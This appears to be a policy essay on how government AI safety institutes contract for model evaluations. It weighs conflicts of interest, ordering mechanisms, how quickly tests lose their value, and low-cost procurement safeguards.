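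None of this shows that an evaluator has biased a result. These firms know how to test models partly because developers have hired them or worked with them, and a government that refused to use any of them would have few experienced suppliers left. But an evaluator that wants another contract from a developer has a reason to test its models leniently. An evaluator that works for both a developer and a government could also weaken the government's test by accident. If the same virologists write questions for an institute and for a developer, the two sets will probably be similar. The developer may then train its model on its own set, which would make the institute's questions too easy even if they stayed secret.

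Standard American government contracts have the clearest rules on conflicts of interest. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), contracting officers must look for outside interests that could bias a supplier's judgment, and avoid or reduce the conflict. The FAR's most direct example is a firm that would evaluate its own products or a competitor's. A firm that evaluates a client's product raises the same problem, but officials have more discretion over how to handle it. Under an other transaction agreement (OTA), these rules apply only if the parties write them in.

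Britain's Procurement Act requires departments to identify and reduce conflicts of interest, but it mainly covers people who influence the award of a contract. It does little about an evaluator who wins fairly and then tests a client's model, so UK AISI would have to address that conflict in the contract.

The EU has the strictest rule on independence. When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, they must be independent of any AI provider. The rule doesn't clearly cover a supplier that only builds the tests. But if the AI Office wanted FAR.AI to evaluate a model, the developer could challenge the appointment by citing FAR.AI's other clients.

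NIST could limit the problem by giving each order to a supplier without ties to the developer. It has five firms under agreement, but for a test of one of Anthropic's models, the work on virology tasks would rule out three. That would leave Battelle and Frontier Design Group, if neither has ties of its own. In a small market, a strict conflict rule can therefore exclude experienced suppliers, and an institute may sometimes do better to use the most experienced firm, even if it has ties to the developer, and have a second team check its scoring.

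### Employees, a federal laboratory or a foundation

An institute can avoid some of these conflicts by doing more of the work itself, because its employees don't depend on AI companies for their next contract. Hiring from industry creates other conflicts, because some top researchers own shares in AI companies. FAS notes that these holdings can complicate government employment.

Employees are also more exposed to political pressure. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought those ties could bring the center more attention and money. Outside partners offer some protection. The results of DualChem came out in October 2026, when the center was no longer publishing its own research. A contract could go further and let an evaluator publish its main findings, without dangerous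 details, if the agency had not done so within a few months.

The federally funded laboratory that FAS proposes would sit between an agency and a contractor. The FAR requires such laboratories to be free of conflicts of interest. FAS describes a prototype that would employ dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS points to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

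That comparison probably understates the cost of the full laboratory. The Software Engineering Institute spends about $186,000 per employee, roughly half of what IFP estimates a government AI researcher would cost. At IFP's rate, 700 people would cost $245 million a year. A laboratory that paid enough to attract people from AI companies would have to be much smaller or much more expensive than the Software Engineering Institute.

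Even with a laboratory, the government would still need its own experts. Before creating one, the Department of Commerce would have to show that it knows enough to evaluate the laboratory's work. FAS expects CAISSI to provide that oversight. FAS also notes that the Energy Department tightened supervision of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement. A center that can't fill its own teams would be more likely to supervise too little.

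A third idea is a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that could raise money from companies and philanthropies. The EPIC Act would create one. IFP thinks it could pay for fellowships and for partnerships that NIST is badly placed to run itself, but says the center would still need public money for its core work. FAS agrees that a foundation couldn't provide technical capacity on the scale required. The foundation could help bring in a dozen researchers for a year or two. Donations from AI companies would raise the same doubts as free cloud credits, and stronger ones if they paid the salaries of people who test the donors' models.

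The bills that would create the foundation and put CAISSI into law will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### Contracting as a way around the shortages

Supporters of faster contracting can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that an agency can often buy expertise sooner than it can hire it. CAISI has no openings, but it can still order work from SecureBio. A contractor can pay a virologist more than the federal pay cap allows, and the center can use that virologist for six weeks without giving them a permanent job.

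Contracts also suit temporary money. An official can't sensibly hire permanent staff with a two-year loan, but can use it to pay for a set of tests. Contracts would also suit the Department of Commerce's fund for one-time expenses, which IFP suggests as another source of money for the center.

Contracts are probably best used to extend a small staff. At IFP's rate, $1 million a year would pay for nearly three employees, or for one employee and two orders the size of SecureBio's first, which was for $331,800. The second option gives the center a wider range of skills, and one expert can probably supervise two suppliers. If the center spent the whole $1 million on suppliers, it would get a third order but have no employee to judge the quality of the work.

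UK AISI already had its own researchers when it hired Pattern Labs, and it had enough money to give Rethink Priorities a £5 million contract. Its fast purchases are good evidence that contracting can add capacity to an institute with staff and money, but much weaker evidence of what contracting could do for an institute with little of either.

If the U.S. Congress approves the White House's request, CAISI's annual appropriation will rise from $10 million to $27 million, and the center will have 34 positions to fill under federal hiring rules. It could spend some of the new money on contracts while it recruits. The later Congress passes the budget, the stronger the case for contracts will be, because the center will have less of the year left to hire people.

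## Which mechanism suits which purchase

An agreement signed in advance, under which officials place orders as needs arise, is probably the best choice for most of what safety institutes buy from outsiders. OTAs suit fewer purchases, mainly those where nobody yet knows what a good product looks like. If an institute has enough staff of its own, they can respond fastest to a surprise.

The table rates each mechanism on speed, waste, lock-in and oversight taken together. All the ratings are judgments, and most rest on a handful of purchases. They assume that the institute has some experts and the legal power to use the mechanism. Someone who cares most about oversight could reasonably rate OTAs and direct awards lower. Pre-agreed ordering includes British orders from a list of approved suppliers, although these orders leave more terms to settle each time.

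| Purchase | OTA | Pre-agreed ordering | Direct award | Contest or bounty | CRADA | In-house work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evaluation methods | Best when the method is unknown | Best when the risk is familiar | Fair for small studies | Fair as a source of ideas | Good if the partner needs no payment | Good, but staff are scarce |
| Repeat test runs | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor | Best |
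| Red-teaming | Fair | Best for a retained team | Fair for a short gap | Good for breadth, poor for secret subjects | Fair, with a developer | Good, especially for secret subjects |
| Compute | Poor, except for new designs | Best | Poor | Unsuitable | Fair | Good for steady or classified work |
| Urgent surprises | Poor | Good if already signed | Fair as a last resort | Poor | Poor unless already signed | Best |

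### Reasons for the ratings

An OTA is most useful for a new evaluation method because the two sides can revise the requirement as they learn. The institute can limit waste by paying two or three firms for small pilots and deciding beforehand what a pilot must show. Similarly, according to GAO, Maven's officials awarded relatively small contracts to several AI vendors before committing to larger ones. The main weakness of an OTA is oversight. If the institute only wants more virology questions of a kind it already uses, an order under an existing agreement is simpler.

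Repeat runs are mostly a job for employees. The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of one long run through a simulated network at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten runs would cost about $850, less than the staff time needed to arrange a contract for them. An institute that pays a supplier for every run also becomes dependent on that supplier. The American center already runs automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes. Outside help makes more sense for runs that need volunteers or a laboratory.

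For red-teaming, an institute could reasonably use both a retained team, which it can redirect, and a contest, which covers many models cheaply. Direct awards can fill a gap of a few weeks, but officials tend to extend them.

Compute is mostly a standard product, so the buyer loses little by agreeing on terms early and comparing prices at each order.

In an urgent case, the institute can use only what is ready. NIST records that the American center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026, the same month it was released according to UK AISI's comparison of release dates. The center needed neither a supplier nor the developer's permission. If an urgent case needs expertise that neither the institute nor its suppliers have, a short direct award may be the only option.

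### How delay uses up a test

A test can lose much of its value while officials are still buying it. Suppose it stays informative for *L* months after they specify it, and they first use it after *T* months, counting both buying and building. The useful share of its life is:

(*L* − *T*) / *L*

If *T* is longer than *L*, the share is zero.

A test might take three months to build and stay informative for eight months from the start of procurement. NIST's competition for chemical and biological tests took 114 days, or about 3.75 months, to reach signed agreements. At that pace, the test would be ready after 6.75 months, with about 16 percent of its life left. An order placed in two weeks under an existing agreement would leave about 56 percent. A nine-month tender would deliver the test four months after it stopped being informative.

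Two weeks is close to the fastest British result, and UK AISI has often taken much longer. For one set of hacking exercises, Contracts Finder (2025) shows that bids closed on August 22, 2024, and work began on December 3, 103 days later. Six of the institute's orders from the approved list have both dates, and the waits were 12, 31, 83, 90, 103 and 103 days, with a median of 87. At that speed, the eight-month test would have about 27 percent of its life left, even without counting the time firms had to write their bids. An institute gets most of the benefit of pre-agreed ordering only if it has also settled the terms and someone is free to approve the order.

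The result depends heavily on *L*. If a test lasts two years, the new competition leaves 72 percent of that life for use, the two-week order 85 percent and the nine-month tender 50 percent. If it lasts five years, the figures are 89, 94 and 80 percent. In these examples, replacing the competition with the two-week order always adds about 3.25 months of use, which is 41 percent of an eight-month life but only 5 percent of a five-year one.

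The formula also assumes that a test is fully informative until it expires. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a more gradual decline, in which the easiest questions stop separating models first. If a test loses information at a steady rate from the day officials specify it, the share of its value left after a delay is the square of the share the formula gives, so delay would waste even more of the test. For the eight-month test, about 2 percent would remain after the new competition and 32 percent after the two-week order.

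Officials can avoid some of this loss without buying any faster. The contract could fix the test's subject and format but leave its difficulty open until the supplier has tried a draft on the newest models. If the supplier sets the difficulty one month before delivery, the test, which has a useful life of eight months, arrives with about 88 percent of that life left, however long the purchase took. This doesn't help in an emergency, because the institute still has to wait for its answer.

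### How long a test lasts

IFP expects tests to "run for many years before needing major updates," and it would hire more engineers at the start, assuming they can later move to other work. If IFP is right, a contracting delay of a few months hardly matters. The eight-month figure, at the other extreme, is how long models took to mostly solve ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark. Such a benchmark may become outdated sooner than a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, because a hazard can involve many steps or practical skills that people rarely write down.

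Hacking tests haven't lasted many years, at least for the strongest models. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and about a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them.

A more expensive test lasted somewhat longer. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £999,600 order from UK AISI for a simulated company network in which an AI agent would try to carry out a complete attack. Bids closed on December 20, 2024, and the contract ended on April 30, 2025. The work took only about seven weeks, but it started two months after the award. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The order closely matches that test. If they are the same, a model first fully solved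 the test about 16 months after the bid deadline, and the institute could use the test for nearly three-quarters of that time.

The network also remained useful after a model first solved it. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, so the test still showed a difference between them. In July, the institute used it to test GLM-5.2, which was then the best downloadable model at hacking. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A test that has become too easy for the leading models can therefore still show when a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with enough hardware.

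Nobody can reliably predict *L* when signing the contract. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the fall of 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability, under a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long, or about 5.5 doublings. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could do doubled every eight months. At that rate, the set would have lasted about 44 months. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, at which the set would have lasted about 26 months.

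By April, after roughly seven months, two models were completing nearly all of the longest tasks. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, so the calculation starts from too low a point, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

The evidence from biology is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests, though SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was an exception among those it examined. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* considers a harder task, designing RNA sequences, on which models still seem to have room to improve. But the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so some tests may seem to remain useful because nobody has given the model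 enough computing time.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest evidence in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They counted a benchmark as saturated when its five best models scored too close together to separate reliably. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 43 percent of those less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old. Nearly half of the oldest benchmarks could therefore still separate the best models, which gives IFP some support. However, the researchers chose benchmarks that were still in use and reported, so tests that were abandoned early are probably missing. A hazard test also doesn't need to rank the top five models, because officials mainly need to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous line.

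IFP is probably right about the software that runs tests, and it may be right about some tests of practical laboratory skill. For tests of hacking and general ability, an institute would be safer assuming that each test will stay useful for frontier models for one to two years, or less if it starts out easy. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends tests on which leading models initially score between 0.1 and 10 percent. It also relays advice from Ofir Press, who created a widely used programming benchmark, to write questions so hard that a model three times better would still score zero. Researchers learn little about progress from a score of zero, but it is useful to a safety institute if the testers gave the model a fair chance. Such tests need more expert time, so they cost more and take longer to build.

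### FEMA's existing contract

The main objection to pre-agreed ordering comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) experience with a disaster-planning tool that it later retired. FEMA ordered the tool through the Federal Supply Schedule, which was quicker than a new contract but left officials unable to require testing after the award. GAO doesn't say why FEMA retired the tool, so the lack of testing may not have been the reason.

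An agency that orders this way saves time by accepting existing terms, which may have been written for a different kind of product. A safety institute's own agreement could also fit its needs poorly, because nobody writing one in 2025 could have listed every test that officials would want in 2027.

The objection is strong against borrowing a general-purpose contract for AI, but weaker against an agreement that an institute writes for itself. FEMA needed a tool by a deadline and had to take the terms on offer, while an institute can negotiate during a quiet period and go through the long competition once. It can also secure some broad rights without predicting the next model. The agreement could give it the right to order a retest on any later model, which would have addressed FEMA's main difficulty. It could also let the institute change the software setup, have a second team repeat the work,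 and make the supplier correct faults at no charge.

Some needs will still fall outside the agreement. NIST could ask for new terms before each yearly extension of its agreements. An institute that has to use someone else's contract could hire a different firm to do the testing. The Army's Project Linchpin, for example, bought test and evaluation services under a contract. Hiring a separate tester costs more, and it works only if the original vendor is required to give the tester access, so officials should check for that requirement before placing the order.

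### Safeguards that cost little time

Six safeguards would deal with most of the problems in earlier purchases. At a guess, they might together add a few weeks to the first agreement and a day or two to each later order, since most of the work happens before an order is urgent or after it is signed.

An institute should sign agreements with several suppliers before it needs them, including at least two for each of the most serious risks. DSIT considered a £19.5 million agreement for evaluations, research and human studies on subjects including chemistry and biology, hacking, red-teaming, criminal misuse and persuasion. Its notice did not divide the work into lots. Separate lots would be better, because a small group of virologists could then join without finding partners in the other fields. The institute should also give the second supplier for each risk occasional paid work.

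The government should own its held-out tests, including the questions, answers and scoring rules. UK AISI's orders for simulated networks already require the supplier to give the institute the solution to every task, and they bar anyone from trying the task details on a model that keeps logs. Ownership would also let the institute change the test or pass it to another firm. This matters because some suppliers sell to both governments and AI companies. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, for example, advertises simulated networks, including dozens of ready-made scenarios, to both. A government test could be too easy if a developer had already practiced on a close copy. To attract good firms, the institute could let them keep ownership of their general-purpose software.

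Keeping a test secret won't stop it from aging, though. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in how public and private benchmarks aged, although only four of their 60 were private. An institute therefore also needs refresh orders, which are options to buy harder questions at a preset price. It could place one whenever the best model scores above a level fixed in advance. If ordering takes two weeks and producing the new questions takes a month, a refresh with an eight-month life would have about 81 percent of that life left when it arrived. Asking the second supplier to bid on some refreshes would reduce lock-in.

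By February 2026, models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Without replacements, the company judged those abilities mainly by surveying 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

With each order, the supplier should disclose which AI developers have paid it in the past two years and whether it has sold them similar tests. A short form would be enough, and officials could then choose another firm or arrange a second check. American officials should also get written consent to publish the answers. A bill to put the American center into law, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would keep information from "covered entities" confidential unless they agreed to its release. These entities include organizations able to evaluate advanced AI as well as those that develop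 it, so the confidentiality rule could cover an evaluator's client list.

Publication after award can't delay a purchase. DSIT published one research order for UK AISI about six weeks after awarding it (Contracts Finder, 2026), but took ten months to publish the contract for the hacking exercises. Thirty days would be a reasonable limit for publishing the supplier's name, the price and the general subject. DSIT could publish the delivery date when the contract ends, and the institute could keep the questions and any unreleased model's name secret.

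Emergency powers should have expiry dates. A contract awarded without competition to deal with a surprise could end after 90 days, with no extension unless other firms have had a chance to compete. The power to award such contracts should also lapse unless legislators renew it. The sunset clause in the House bill would instead end the center's legal basis after five years. Legislators could let the center continue and put a much shorter limit, perhaps two years, on any power to skip competition.
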